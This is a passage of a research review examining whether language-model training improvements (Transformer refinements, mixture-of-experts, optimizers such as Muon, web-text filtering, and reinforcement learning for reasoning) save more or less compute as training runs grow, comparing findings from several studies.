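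Transferring settings to longer training runs is harder. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) notes that μP does not directly cover larger amounts of data, and *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) calls this a major challenge. According to research cited in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), the transfer works mainly early in training unless developers also adjust weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. Developers may not need the full μP method, since *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) finds that one change to the standard set-up transfers settings about as well. They can also fit a scaling law for the learning rate itself, as both Porian and colleagues and Gundlach and colleagues did.

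These methods are most valuable in large runs because they replace a search that would take too much compute at that size, though they may not lower the loss by more there. In Porian and colleagues' experiments, better tuning and a shorter warmup each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nats per token in the smallest runs but barely changed it in the largest. Those runs used less than 10^20 FLOP, though, so they don't show how much a poorly chosen learning rate would raise the loss at the frontier. Compute-equivalent gain misses most of this value because it usually counts only the final run, not the trials before it.

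## Which other improvements gain, keep or lose value as compute grows?

The Transformer and the Chinchilla rule both save a larger percentage of compute in larger runs, but the many smaller changes that developers also adopted vary. Most refinements to the Transformer seem to save a roughly constant percentage. Mixture-of-experts models probably save a larger percentage as runs grow, while filtering training text saves a smaller one. Researchers disagree about how the savings from new optimizers change with scale.

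Improvements can fail to carry over to new settings. In 2021 Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google retested many published changes to the Transformer in one codebase and found that most brought no meaningful improvement. A year later Yi Tay and colleagues compared ten network designs at several sizes and found that the best design at one size was often not the best at another.

### Small changes to the Transformer

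Gundlach and colleagues measured several changes separately by reverting one component at a time in a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach. Each run trained on 20 tokens per parameter, using about 1.6 × 10^15 FLOP, and they tried at least three learning rates for each version.

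Normalizing the network's numbers before each layer instead of after it saved the most, a factor of 1.87, and a simpler form of normalization added 9%. Rotary position encoding saved a factor of 1.44 over the wave-shaped position codes of the original Transformer. It rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so the match between two tokens depends on how far apart they are. SwiGLU, a newer nonlinear function for the small network that processes each token, saved a factor of 1.17 even after counting its extra parameters. Outside the architecture, the largest gain was a factor of 1.67 from using AdamW instead of SGD, while the choice of learning-rate schedule made less than 5% difference.

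Measurements at a single model size can't show whether these gains stay constant as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues also trained an early-style Transformer at many sizes, without four of the changes (SwiGLU, rotary positions, the newer normalization and the newer schedule). Its scaling exponent was only 0.004 below the modern Transformer's. If this difference is real, the combined gain from the four changes grows by about 10% for every tenfold increase in compute, so it would double between 10^15 and 10^22 FLOP. The Transformer's gain over the LSTM grows much faster, by 90% for every tenfold increase. An error of 0.004 in one exponent would also be enough to remove the growth in the combined gain.

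They infer that none of the four changes depends much on scale. This is likely but doesn't strictly follow, because a change that gains value with scale could cancel out one that loses it. They also found nearly the same slope with SGD as with AdamW.

### Why the gains may not multiply

Most estimates of algorithmic progress assume that separate gains multiply, so if one change cuts the compute needed by a factor of two and another by a factor of three, together they cut it by a factor of six. Multiplying the separate gains for the four Transformer changes predicts a combined gain of 3.55, but Gundlach and colleagues measured only 1.33.

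They compare testing an old component in a modern network to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would probably do worse there than in the car it was built for, so the test would overstate how much better modern engines are. Similarly, an old component may fit badly with a network's newer parts, even though the old components worked well enough together. The best optimizer also depends on the network. Adam improves the training of Transformers, but the best LSTMs mostly used plain SGD or RMSProp, another older optimizer.

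The size of the shortfall is uncertain. The figure of 1.33 comes from curves fitted to models of many sizes. Individual training curves instead give a combined gain of 2.7, only 24% below the prediction. The separate gains came from runs at one model size, so 2.7 may be the fairer comparison.

A second test compared the LSTM with the modern Transformer. The predicted gain was 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9. The prediction includes the same four changes as in the first test, and the measured gain falls short by a factor of 2.7 in both, so the second test seems to repeat the first and adds little independent evidence.

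Other experiments suggest that gains do sometimes multiply. Sanderson and colleagues added changes to an older-style model instead of removing them from a modern one. In their smaller model, layer normalization, rotary positions and a faster way to compute attention gave separate gains of 1.84, 1.87 and 1.06. The product of these is 3.65, and the three changes together gave a gain of 3.48. In their larger model, the product of the separate gains was 1.92 and the combined gain was 1.80. The order in which researchers make changes may matter, as the car analogy implies, but the two groups also tested different changes on models of different sizes.

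### Two sizes of nanoGPT

Sanderson and colleagues designed these experiments to test their distinction between compute-dependent and compute-independent methods. They used nanoGPT, a small public version of GPT-2, with about 50 million or 110 million parameters, and trained every version for 50,000 steps. If a changed model reached the unchanged model's final loss after 25,000 steps, its gain was 2. If a changed model never reached that loss, they took its own best loss as the target and checked when the unchanged model had reached it.

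| Change | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary positions | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| All three together | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |

They had expected the first three changes to help at any size, and the last two to help only at larger scale. Multi-query attention makes the parallel parts of an attention layer share one set of keys and values, which saves memory when the model generates text. Sparse attention connects each token to only some of the earlier ones, which reduces the arithmetic needed for long texts. Both made the small model learn less efficiently but had little effect on the larger model's efficiency.

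The first three changes helped at both sizes, but their combined gain nearly halved when the model roughly doubled in size. The drop may reflect the fixed number of steps, which left the larger model further from the end of useful training. With only two sizes, it is hard to tell a trend from noise.

The results for the last two changes are also inconsistent. In the larger model, the lowest losses were 3.535 with multi-query attention, 3.418 with sparse attention and 3.542 with neither. Both changed models therefore reached the target. By the definition above, their gains should be at least 1, but the published values are 0.93 and 0.96. If the losses are right, the gains from these methods grew more with model size than the table indicates. Sparse attention is used to save arithmetic within each step, and counting steps leaves out that saving.

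FlashAttention computes the same attention while moving less data inside the chip. It saves no FLOP, so one would expect a gain of about 1, but it shortened training. Its speedup grew with scale, from 1.3x for the small model (106 to 83 minutes) to 1.5x for the larger one (484 to 320 minutes).

### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model has many small networks, called experts, in a layer where a dense Transformer has one. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA model with 512 experts in such a layer. Each token uses six of them, plus a shared expert that all tokens use. The model has 72 billion parameters but uses 8 billion of them for any one token.

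Its arithmetic per token is therefore close to that of a dense model with 8 billion parameters. But the idle parameters still take up memory. At two bytes each, the weights need 144 gigabytes instead of 16, so developers have to spread the experts over several chips and send tokens between them. Compute-equivalent gain leaves out this extra memory and communication because it counts only arithmetic.

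Experts also learn from less text than the rest of the model. If a layer has N experts and each token uses k of them, each expert receives k/N of the tokens on average. In the NVIDIA model, that fraction is 1.2%, so a batch of 25 million tokens gives each expert about 295,000, and a run of a trillion tokens gives it about 12 billion. In a small run of 20 billion tokens, each expert would receive about 230 million. This is one plausible reason why experts would be worth more in large runs.

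In 2022 Aidan Clark and colleagues at DeepMind made the first systematic measurements and found that the benefit of routing shrank as models grew. But they trained every model on the same amount of text, so their larger models had less text per parameter. In 2024 Jakub Krajewski and colleagues let the amount of text grow, also varied the size of the experts, and found that the saving over dense models grew with scale.

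*Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) extends this with more than 300 trained models. It defines the saving as the compute of a dense model divided by that of an equally good mixture-of-experts model, and finds that it follows a power law in both total compute and the share of parameters that is active. The saving also depends on the size of the experts, for which the best range is stable, but shared experts make little difference. At a scale of about 10^22 FLOP, a 17.5-billion-parameter model designed using the resulting formula matched a dense model that used more than seven times the compute.

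Sanderson and colleagues estimated a similar figure, 7 to 11, without training any such models. The lower end is the speedup Google reported for its Switch Transformer over a dense model with the same arithmetic per token. The upper end is the chip time used to train Llama 3.1 405B divided by that used to train DeepSeek-V3, two models that differ in many other ways.

Gundlach and colleagues instead assume a constant twofold gain. They did not run experiments either, because routing is hard to get working in very small models, so they based the figure on earlier comparisons. One, on images, found a gain slightly below twofold, another suggested a much smaller gain, and a third found a larger one but did not hold compute equal.

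The estimates differ partly because they describe different designs. A mixture-of-experts model that uses a twentieth of its parameters for each token can save far more compute than one that uses a quarter. Developers learned only gradually how to use many experts, and Gundlach and colleagues exclude the newer designs because their accounting stops in 2023. They acknowledge that the gains from adding experts might depend on scale.

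A flat factor of 2 is therefore reasonable for early designs but probably too low for current ones. Because they assume a constant gain of 2, they calculate that a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models would show no progress relative to dense Transformers. If the gain rises with compute, the same series would show steady progress.

The evidence that the gain grows with compute is fairly good, since two research groups found this with many trained models. But it applies to developers who adjust the number of experts, their size and the amount of training text together. The gain is also measured only in arithmetic, and a developer short of memory or fast connections between chips would gain less.

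### New optimizers

AdamW updates each weight separately, dividing its error signal by the signal's typical recent size. Muon, which Keller Jordan introduced in 2024, treats the weights of a layer as one matrix. One can write the proposed update M as

M = U·Σ·Vᵀ

where U and Vᵀ contain a set of directions and Σ contains the strength of each. Muon uses approximately U·Vᵀ, which gives every direction the same strength, so the weights also move along directions in which the signal is weak. SOAP and Shampoo are related optimizers that also work on whole matrices.

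Early reports claimed that such optimizers needed only half the compute of AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, argue that many of these claims came from comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW. They made training a 100-million-parameter model up to twice as fast by changing only AdamW's learning rate in a widely copied recipe, a gain as large as most of the claimed improvements.

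They then compared eleven optimizers on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on one to eight times the Chinchilla amount of text. They tuned the smaller models one setting at a time until no further change helped, then extrapolated from those results to choose settings for the largest. The gain over AdamW never exceeded a factor of 1.4. For Muon and SOAP, it fell to about 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters, and at that size Muon also brought no clear improvement on standard tests. Extending their fitted curves, they predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter.

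The gain shrank as models grew, but at a fixed model size it rose with the amount of training text. Many developers now train small models on far more text than the Chinchilla rule advises, so the decline with model size might matter less to them. Still, the gain of 1.1 came from runs with 193 billion tokens, eight times the Chinchilla amount, so at that model size the gain was small even with extra text.

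Wen and colleagues also warn against judging optimizers partway through training, because the loss curves can cross several times as the learning rate falls. This concern also applies to the nanoGPT experiments, which measure when a changed model first reaches a target loss during its run.

### Does better tuning preserve the gain?

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, attribute the decline to poorly chosen settings for the larger models. They tuned each optimizer thoroughly on a model with 190 million parameters, then used theory to adapt the settings to larger ones. They scaled the learning rate with a version of μP derived for each optimizer and set weight decay in inverse proportion to the model's width. With these rules, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo all kept a gain of about 1.4 in models of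 up to 1.4 billion parameters. When they left the settings unchanged as models grew, the gain quickly disappeared. With a rule that suits AdamW, Muon's gain still fell to less than 1.1 for the largest model.

Small errors have such large effects because loss falls slowly with compute. Qiu and colleagues point out that, with a scaling exponent of 0.05, a 2% change in loss corresponds to a change of about 40% in compute. The difference between a gain of 1.1 and one of 1.4 is only about 1.2% of the loss.

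The two studies also handled weight decay differently. Wen and colleagues found that AdamW's best weight decay shifts with scale, so they retuned it, but for Muon they retuned only the learning rate. Qiu and colleagues found that adjusting Muon's weight decay matters about as much as adjusting its learning rate. This difference could explain much of the disagreement, although the studies also used different data and batch sizes. Qiu and colleagues also tested only at 20 tokens per parameter in these comparisons.

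Results from 2026 mostly fit a constant or slowly declining gain. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction of Weight Vectors* (June 2026) finds almost the same exponent, about 0.05, for AdamW, Muon and a new Muon variant, with gains at one fixed loss of 1.55 for Muon and 2.01 for the variant. Its fit assumes a loss floor of zero, which is harmless within the measured range but makes extrapolation risky. By contrast, *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports that gains from Muon and from its own optimizer, ADANA, shrink at larger scales. Changing one of ADANA's settings improved its scaling, so here too part of the decline came from tuning.

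Tuning can also hide how an advantage grows with model size. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) examines a version of Muon that changes the strength of weight decay during training. With shared settings it looked much better than ordinary Muon, but once each version had its own best settings, about 90% of the advantage disappeared in the smallest models. The share that remained rose with model size, from 10% to 13% to 21%. These models had only 1.9 to 15 million active parameters, so the results are weak evidence about large runs, but an advantage can evidently be much smaller than reported and still grow.

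In theory, the slope could also change. In *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, Ramani and Jain (2026) studied a simplified network in which only the last layer learns. On data meant to resemble natural language, the loss fell with model size with an exponent of 0.31 for a stand-in for Muon and 0.16 for a stand-in for AdamW. If real language models behaved like this, Muon's advantage would grow greatly with scale, but none of the experiments above found this. Ramani and Jain leave open whether the result transfers to real models, since their network leaves out most of what a Transformer learns.

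The largest comparison comes from Khona and colleagues, who used Muon to train NVIDIA's 72-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, using about 5 × 10^22 FLOP. The model averaged 63.5% on coding tests, compared with 59.0% for the one trained with AdamW, but scored lower on mathematics, with 80.8% compared with 84.0%. Khona and colleagues don't estimate how much compute Muon saved, so the result shows that Muon works at this scale but not whether its gain has shrunk.

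Muon may still be worth more in large runs because it works well with large batches, which help to keep many chips busy. In that comparison, Muon processed twice as many tokens per update as AdamW. Khona and colleagues found across their experiments that AdamW got worse with very large batches, while Muon and SOAP kept learning efficiently with batches of up to 100 million tokens. The switch from SGD to AdamW had a similar benefit, which the number of FLOP saved does not reflect.

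### Filtering the training text

Developers usually train on a small, cleaned part of the web. Their main source is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and one well-known set of filters keeps only about 2% of it. When a developer has more text than it has compute to train on, removing the worst text makes each training step more useful. But with enough compute, the developer runs out of filtered text and has to repeat it, even though the discarded text still contains information the model hasn't seen.

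In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested this on a random 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl. They trained models of several sizes on the full sample and on five filtered versions that kept between 2% and 50% of it, and varied the number of passes over the text. They then measured the loss on three separate collections of fairly clean text.

The unfiltered sample gave the worst results at low compute but the best at high compute, provided the model was large enough. A model with 15 million parameters seemed unlikely to do better on unfiltered text than on most of the filtered versions, but models with 330 million or more eventually did. Repetition helps explain this. RefinedWeb, one of the stricter filters, leaves about 87 million tokens of the sample, so training on 10 billion tokens repeats them 115 times, compared with 15 times for the full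 sample.

Larger models also cope better with bad text. The researchers added documents with their words shuffled into random order. This hurt the smallest model, but after about 11 billion tokens of training, a model with 330 million parameters did better with most amounts of shuffled text than with none. A model can still learn from a shuffled document about France that "Paris" and "France" tend to appear together. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model has enough capacity to learn from poor text without disturbing what it learns from good text. They also stress that false statements in otherwise normal text would be more harmful, although they found few of these in a small check.

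The crossover moves to higher compute as the collection grows. For a model with a billion parameters, unfiltered text overtook RefinedWeb after about one pass through a sample of 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion, and ten passes through 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate to a full archive of 240 trillion tokens and put the crossover near 10^30 FLOP, about 2,000 times the compute of the largest training run they cite. This figure is only a rough guide, because the archive is 24,000 times the size of their biggest sample.

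Filtering therefore still helps at current budgets, and Mohri and colleagues expect it to remain important wherever compute is the bottleneck. But its gain falls as compute grows relative to the available text, and could eventually drop below 1. Training partly on text written by other models might delay the decline by supplying more good text. The estimate covers only dense models and one filter, and a better filter could remain useful for longer.

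### The measured gains side by side

The separate ablations that found constant gains used about 10^15 FLOP, roughly ten million times less compute than the largest mixture-of-experts comparison. A gain that looks constant over the small sizes tested could still grow or shrink at larger scales.

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Scale tested | Trend as runs grow | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
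| SwiGLU | 1.17× | 3.6 million parameters | About constant | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Rotary positions | 1.44× | 3.6 million parameters | About constant | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Normalization before each layer | 1.87× | 3.6 million parameters | About constant | Gundlach and colleagues |
| AdamW instead of SGD | 1.67× | 3.6 million parameters | About constant | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Layer normalization, rotary positions and FlashAttention | 3.5×, then 1.8× | 50 and 110 million parameters | Shrinking, from two sizes | Sanderson and colleagues |
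| Multi-query attention | 0.67×, then 0.93× | 50 and 110 million parameters | Growing, from two sizes | Sanderson and colleagues |
| Sparse attention | 0.52×, then 0.96× | 50 and 110 million parameters | Growing, from two sizes | Sanderson and colleagues |
| Mixture of experts, early designs | About 2× | Various earlier studies | Assumed constant | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Mixture of experts, newer designs | More than 7× | About 10^22 FLOP | Growing | *Towards Greater Leverage* |
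| Muon and SOAP instead of AdamW | Up to 1.4×, then 1.1× | 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters | Shrinking | Wen and colleagues |
| Muon, SOAP and Shampoo instead of AdamW | About 1.4× | 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters | About constant | Qiu and colleagues |
| Filtering web text | Above 1× until the crossover | Samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens | Shrinking | Mohri and colleagues |

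## Does training by reinforcement learning depend on scale too?

The gains measured so far are mostly savings in pretraining compute. Pretraining is the stage where a language model learns to predict text. Since 2024, much of the improvement in models' mathematics and programming has come from a later stage, reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. Models trained this way are called reasoning models because they usually write a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

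There is fairly good evidence that some RL methods help only in long RL runs. RL probably also helps models more when they have had more pretraining, but nobody has measured this in a way that allows comparison with the Transformer or the Chinchilla rule.

### Why RL needs a capable starting model

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained an early reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. A program compared answers to mathematics problems with the known result and ran computer code against tests. A right answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, leaving aside a second reward for using the required format. The algorithm then scored each attempt against the others on the same question:

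advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes the text of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and that of attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If only one of 16 attempts is right, its advantage is 3.9, and each wrong attempt gets −0.26. If all 16 are wrong or all 16 are right, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question.

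A model that solves a problem with probability p has a chance of 1 − (1 − p)^n of at least one success in n attempts:

| Success rate | Attempts per success, on average | At least one success in 16 | At least one success in 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 0.16% | 0.64% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 100 | 15% | 47% |
| 5% | 20 | 56% | 96% |

With 64 attempts per question, a model with a 5% success rate learns from nearly every question, while one with a 0.01% success rate learns from about one in 157. Both models use compute for all 64 attempts at every question, including the questions they don't learn from.

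A fairly small difference in ability can produce this gap. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a problem right. If it gets each step right 40% of the time, it solves the problem 0.01% of the time. At 74% per step, it solves the problem 5% of the time. So if more pretraining made the model a little less than twice as reliable on each step, the model would solve the problem almost 500 times as often.

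Reinforcement learning (RL) does not require a fixed minimum model size, because developers can choose easier problems or first train the model on worked solutions. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) finds that RL adds new ability only if pretraining left room for improvement and the problems are neither too easy nor too hard for the model. A weak model can learn from easy problems and move on to harder ones, though this may take a lot of compute.

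### The ceiling and the speed of an RL run

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing RL methods. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems. Every 100 updates, they measured how often it solved 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the results:

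R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the success rate after RL compute C, and R0 is the rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the run approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its eventual improvement, and B is the steepness of the curve. In a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, a curve of this form fitted to the first half closely predicted the second half. A power law fitted to the same early data predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem, although the run was levelling off near 65%.

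Some choices change the ceiling, and others mainly change how quickly the model approaches it. Letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 raised the fitted ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645, more than the error margin of 0.02. But C_mid, the compute needed to make half of the eventual improvement, rose from 2,542 to 11,272 GPU-hours. By the fitted curves, the run with longer answers has made only about 6% of its eventual improvement after 2,542 GPU-hours. A developer who stopped there would reject the method that eventually performs better. Larger batches had a similar effect.

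The compute-equivalent gain from longer answers is therefore below 1 at a low target. At a target of 0.63, the gain has no finite value because the run with shorter answers would never reach that target.

It is less clear which other choices affect the ceiling. Khatri and colleagues started from a basic recipe and raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 by calculating the network's final layer more precisely. A different loss function also raised it considerably, while changes to how they averaged the loss or normalized the advantages mattered less. But when they combined the best options and reverted them one at a time, every version had about the same ceiling, even those without the more precise layer or the new loss function. The versions differed mainly in speed. The value of a component therefore depends on the rest of the recipe, as with the small changes to the Transformer.

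Researchers can compare these methods without the largest runs. In the experiments that reverted one component, curves fitted to the first 8,000 GPU-hours predicted results at 16,000. Even so, a single run of 16,000 GPU-hours is beyond the means of most university groups.

### Direct RL and learning from a larger model

Guo and colleagues tested whether a smaller model could learn to reason through RL alone. They trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, for more than 10,000 steps of RL. For comparison, they trained a model of the same size without RL, using 800,000 examples generated with their large reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. Training one model on another's output is called distillation.

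| Test | Direct RL | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

The 32-billion-parameter model could evidently use better ways of reasoning than it found through its own RL. This fits the idea that a stronger model discovers strategies more easily and a weaker one can then copy them. But the comparison leaves out the compute used to make DeepSeek-R1, and it doesn't vary the size of the model trained with RL.

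A comparison with DeepSeek-R1-Zero comes closer to such a test, because that model also learned through RL without worked solutions. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, while the smaller model reached 47.0%. Its starting model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so the two models do similar amounts of arithmetic per token. The difference in scores could come from the total number of parameters or from the training data, so it does not establish an effect of pretraining compute.

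Guo and colleagues also report that RL repeatedly failed to meaningfully improve AIME scores in two early models, one with 7 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion. As their answers got longer, the models tended to repeat themselves. But with RL, Qwen2-Math-7B, another 7-billion-parameter model that specialises in mathematics, reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the standard version tuned to follow instructions. So the success of RL depends on what a model learned in pretraining as well as on its size.

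### Starting models of different sizes

In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) applied the same RL algorithm to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They found that the error rate, the share of test problems a model gets wrong, fell roughly as a power of RL compute. The exponent k grew with model size N but levelled off:

k(N) = K_max / (1 + N_0/N)

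For the base models (those without instruction tuning), one of their fits gives K_max = 0.135 and N_0 = 13.1 billion, which implies the following:

| Parameters | Exponent k | Fall in error rate from 10 times the RL compute | Score after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.005 | 1% | 7.0% |
| 7 billion | 0.047 | 10% | 33.8% |
| 32 billion | 0.096 | 20% | 54.0% |
| 72 billion | 0.114 | 23% | 60.7% |

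Larger models improved faster, but most of the difference was between the small and medium sizes. At low RL budgets, the 32-billion-parameter model outperformed the largest one because it could train for more steps with the same compute.

Part of the trend may come from measuring error rate. A weak model that goes from 1% to 4% right quadruples its correct answers, but its error rate falls by only 3%. A stronger model that goes from 40% to 58% increases its correct answers by less than half, yet its error rate falls by 30%. The exponent would therefore make RL look far more effective for the stronger model.

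Khatri and colleagues also found a higher ceiling for a larger model. Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 17 billion parameters per token, had a fitted ceiling of 0.710, compared with 0.610 for the 8-billion-parameter model. It outperformed the smaller model with a sixth of the RL compute. But the two models also differ in design and earlier training, so size may not explain all of the difference.

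### The same model with more pretraining

To separate the effect of pretraining from that of size, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, turned to chess, where they could afford to vary both. They pretrained small language models on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then used RL on puzzles with one correct solution. For the RL experiments, they used models with 20 to 680 million parameters, saved at many points in pretraining. Over the range they studied, results fitted the formula

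R = f(pretraining loss) + g(N, T)·(log C_RL − log C_ref)

R is the share of puzzles solved in one attempt, C_RL is the RL compute, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount. The function f gives the score at C_ref, and g gives the points gained from each tenfold increase in RL compute. A lower pretraining loss predicted a higher score almost perfectly. The slope g rose with the number of pretraining tokens T and, more weakly, with model size N. Extra RL compute therefore improved models more when they had more pretraining, so pretraining and RL compute are complements in the economists' sense.

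For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share of compute for RL also rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. Starting RL early from a weak model was a poor use of compute, but once pretraining had produced a good enough model, more of the budget should go to RL.

Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a one-billion-parameter language model trained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. Their result supports the pattern, but it covers only one model size and one subject. They also caution that the slope is a local trend that flattens as models approach a perfect score.

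In the larger chess models, RL raised the chance of solving a puzzle in one attempt but barely changed the chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. More pretraining was often the better way to raise the 16-attempt success rate. Much of RL's benefit in these models therefore came from making them do reliably what they could already do sometimes. On hard puzzles, RL also raised the probability of correct moves that the model had given less than a 5% chance, but it reinforced some wrong moves too.

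### How much pretraining compute is RL worth?

Anson Ho and a co-author, Berg, estimated for Epoch AI in 2025 that training early models to reason improved their results on some benchmarks about as much as using 10 times the pretraining compute. This figure is not comparable with the Transformer's gain, which was measured by loss. RL rewards right answers and may not improve the prediction of ordinary text, so its gain measured by loss could be close to 1, meaning almost no improvement, even if it greatly improves performance in mathematics.

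Reasoning models also use more compute to answer. On a set of competition problems from 2024, Guo and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning, while OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. Extra tokens alone don't explain the difference, since taking the most common of 64 answers from GPT-4o raised its score on AIME 2024 only from 9.3% to 13.4%, far below DeepSeek-R1's 79.8%. But an estimate of the gain based only on training compute leaves out the 12-fold difference in answer length.

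A single figure of 10 also doesn't show whether the gain grows with scale. Larger improvements in test scores don't settle this either, because RL can add more points to a larger model even as its compute-equivalent gain shrinks. Suppose each tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds 2 points to a small model's score and 15 points to a large model's. If RL adds 4 points to the small model and 15 to the large one, it is equivalent to 100 times the pretraining compute for the small model but only 10 times for the large one.

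No public study gives RL's compute-equivalent gain as a function of pretraining compute. Shen and colleagues come closest, but their formula predicts a score and cannot describe a model with no RL, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Epoch AI notes that developers of commercial models publish too little about their post-training compute to establish a trend.

Differences in earlier training make models even harder to compare. DeepSeek's starting model was trained on a lot of mathematics and code, and on web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models, which may have taught it some reasoning before RL began. When Tan and colleagues repeated their experiment with Meta's Llama 3, the 70-billion-parameter model reached about 50% on the held-out problems, compared with about 59% for the similarly sized Qwen model. The RL set-up was the same, so the difference came from the models'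 design or earlier training.

In Forethought's notes of August 2026, Tillman considers it "rather likely" that RL for reasoning depends strongly on scale, but finds no conclusive evidence. One argument is that a model needs some initial success for RL to work, and another is that small models level off at much lower performance. Tillman adds that RL may matter most for tasks unlike those in training, where researchers have no agreed way to measure its effect. The effect can differ greatly between tasks. When Tan and colleagues used RL to train models on mathematics, scores improved on other mathematics tests but hardly changed on code and science, and some larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

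Several small models improve with RL, including the 20-million-parameter chess model and Qwen2-Math-7B. Khatri and colleagues also cite ProRL, which used 16,000 GPU-hours of RL to bring a 1.5-billion-parameter model level with larger ones on some benchmarks. These cases rule out the claim that RL does nothing below a certain size, and they suggest that some progress in RL would be possible without larger models. RL could still help more as scale increases. The chess results make this plausible, because extra RL compute brought larger gains in models with more pretraining, even when model size stayed the same. Tillman's view is therefore reasonable, but the evidence is not enough to justify the word "strongly".

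## How much measured progress is left when compute is held fixed?

Some of the best-known methods save a larger share of compute in larger runs, so part of what looks like progress in methods may be due to growth in compute. The 2024 estimate that language-model methods became 22,000 times more efficient could not separate the two, because it assumed the same scaling exponents for every network. Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate them by adding up the efficiency gains from individual changes, first at the scale of their own experiments and then at the scale of a large 2023 training run. The changes they could identify make training less than 100 times more efficient in small runs and thousands of times more efficient in large ones. Other researchers think better training data explains most of the progress.

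### Adding up the gains at two scales

In runs of about 10^15 FLOP, the modern Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach the same loss. This figure covers both the change of network and the small refinements. Gundlach and colleagues took three more gains from other studies: 2× for mixture-of-experts models, 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for better tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Multiplied together, the four gains come to about 76×, which is 290 times smaller than the 2024 estimate.

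They then extended their fitted curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a 2023 compute budget:

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer, using Kaplan's rule | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Scale-invariant refinements | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360× | 100% |

Because separate gains multiply, the last column shows each one's share of the total's logarithm. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000×. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the rest could come from data selection, tokenizers, many small innovations they did not study, or errors in their exponents. The first version of their paper gave a total of 6,930×, which many discussions still use.

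The small-run and large-run totals do not seem to cover the same changes. On the published curves, a modern Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP matches an LSTM trained with about 3,600 times as much compute, before any allowance for mixture of experts, datasets or tokenizers. The large-run total of 3,360× therefore appears to leave out those three, which contribute a factor of 9.6 to the small-run total. Including them would raise the large-run total to about 32,000×, more than the estimate it was meant to explain. The fairest comparison is between 7.9× for small runs and 3,360× for large runs, since both are gains of the modern Transformer over the LSTM.

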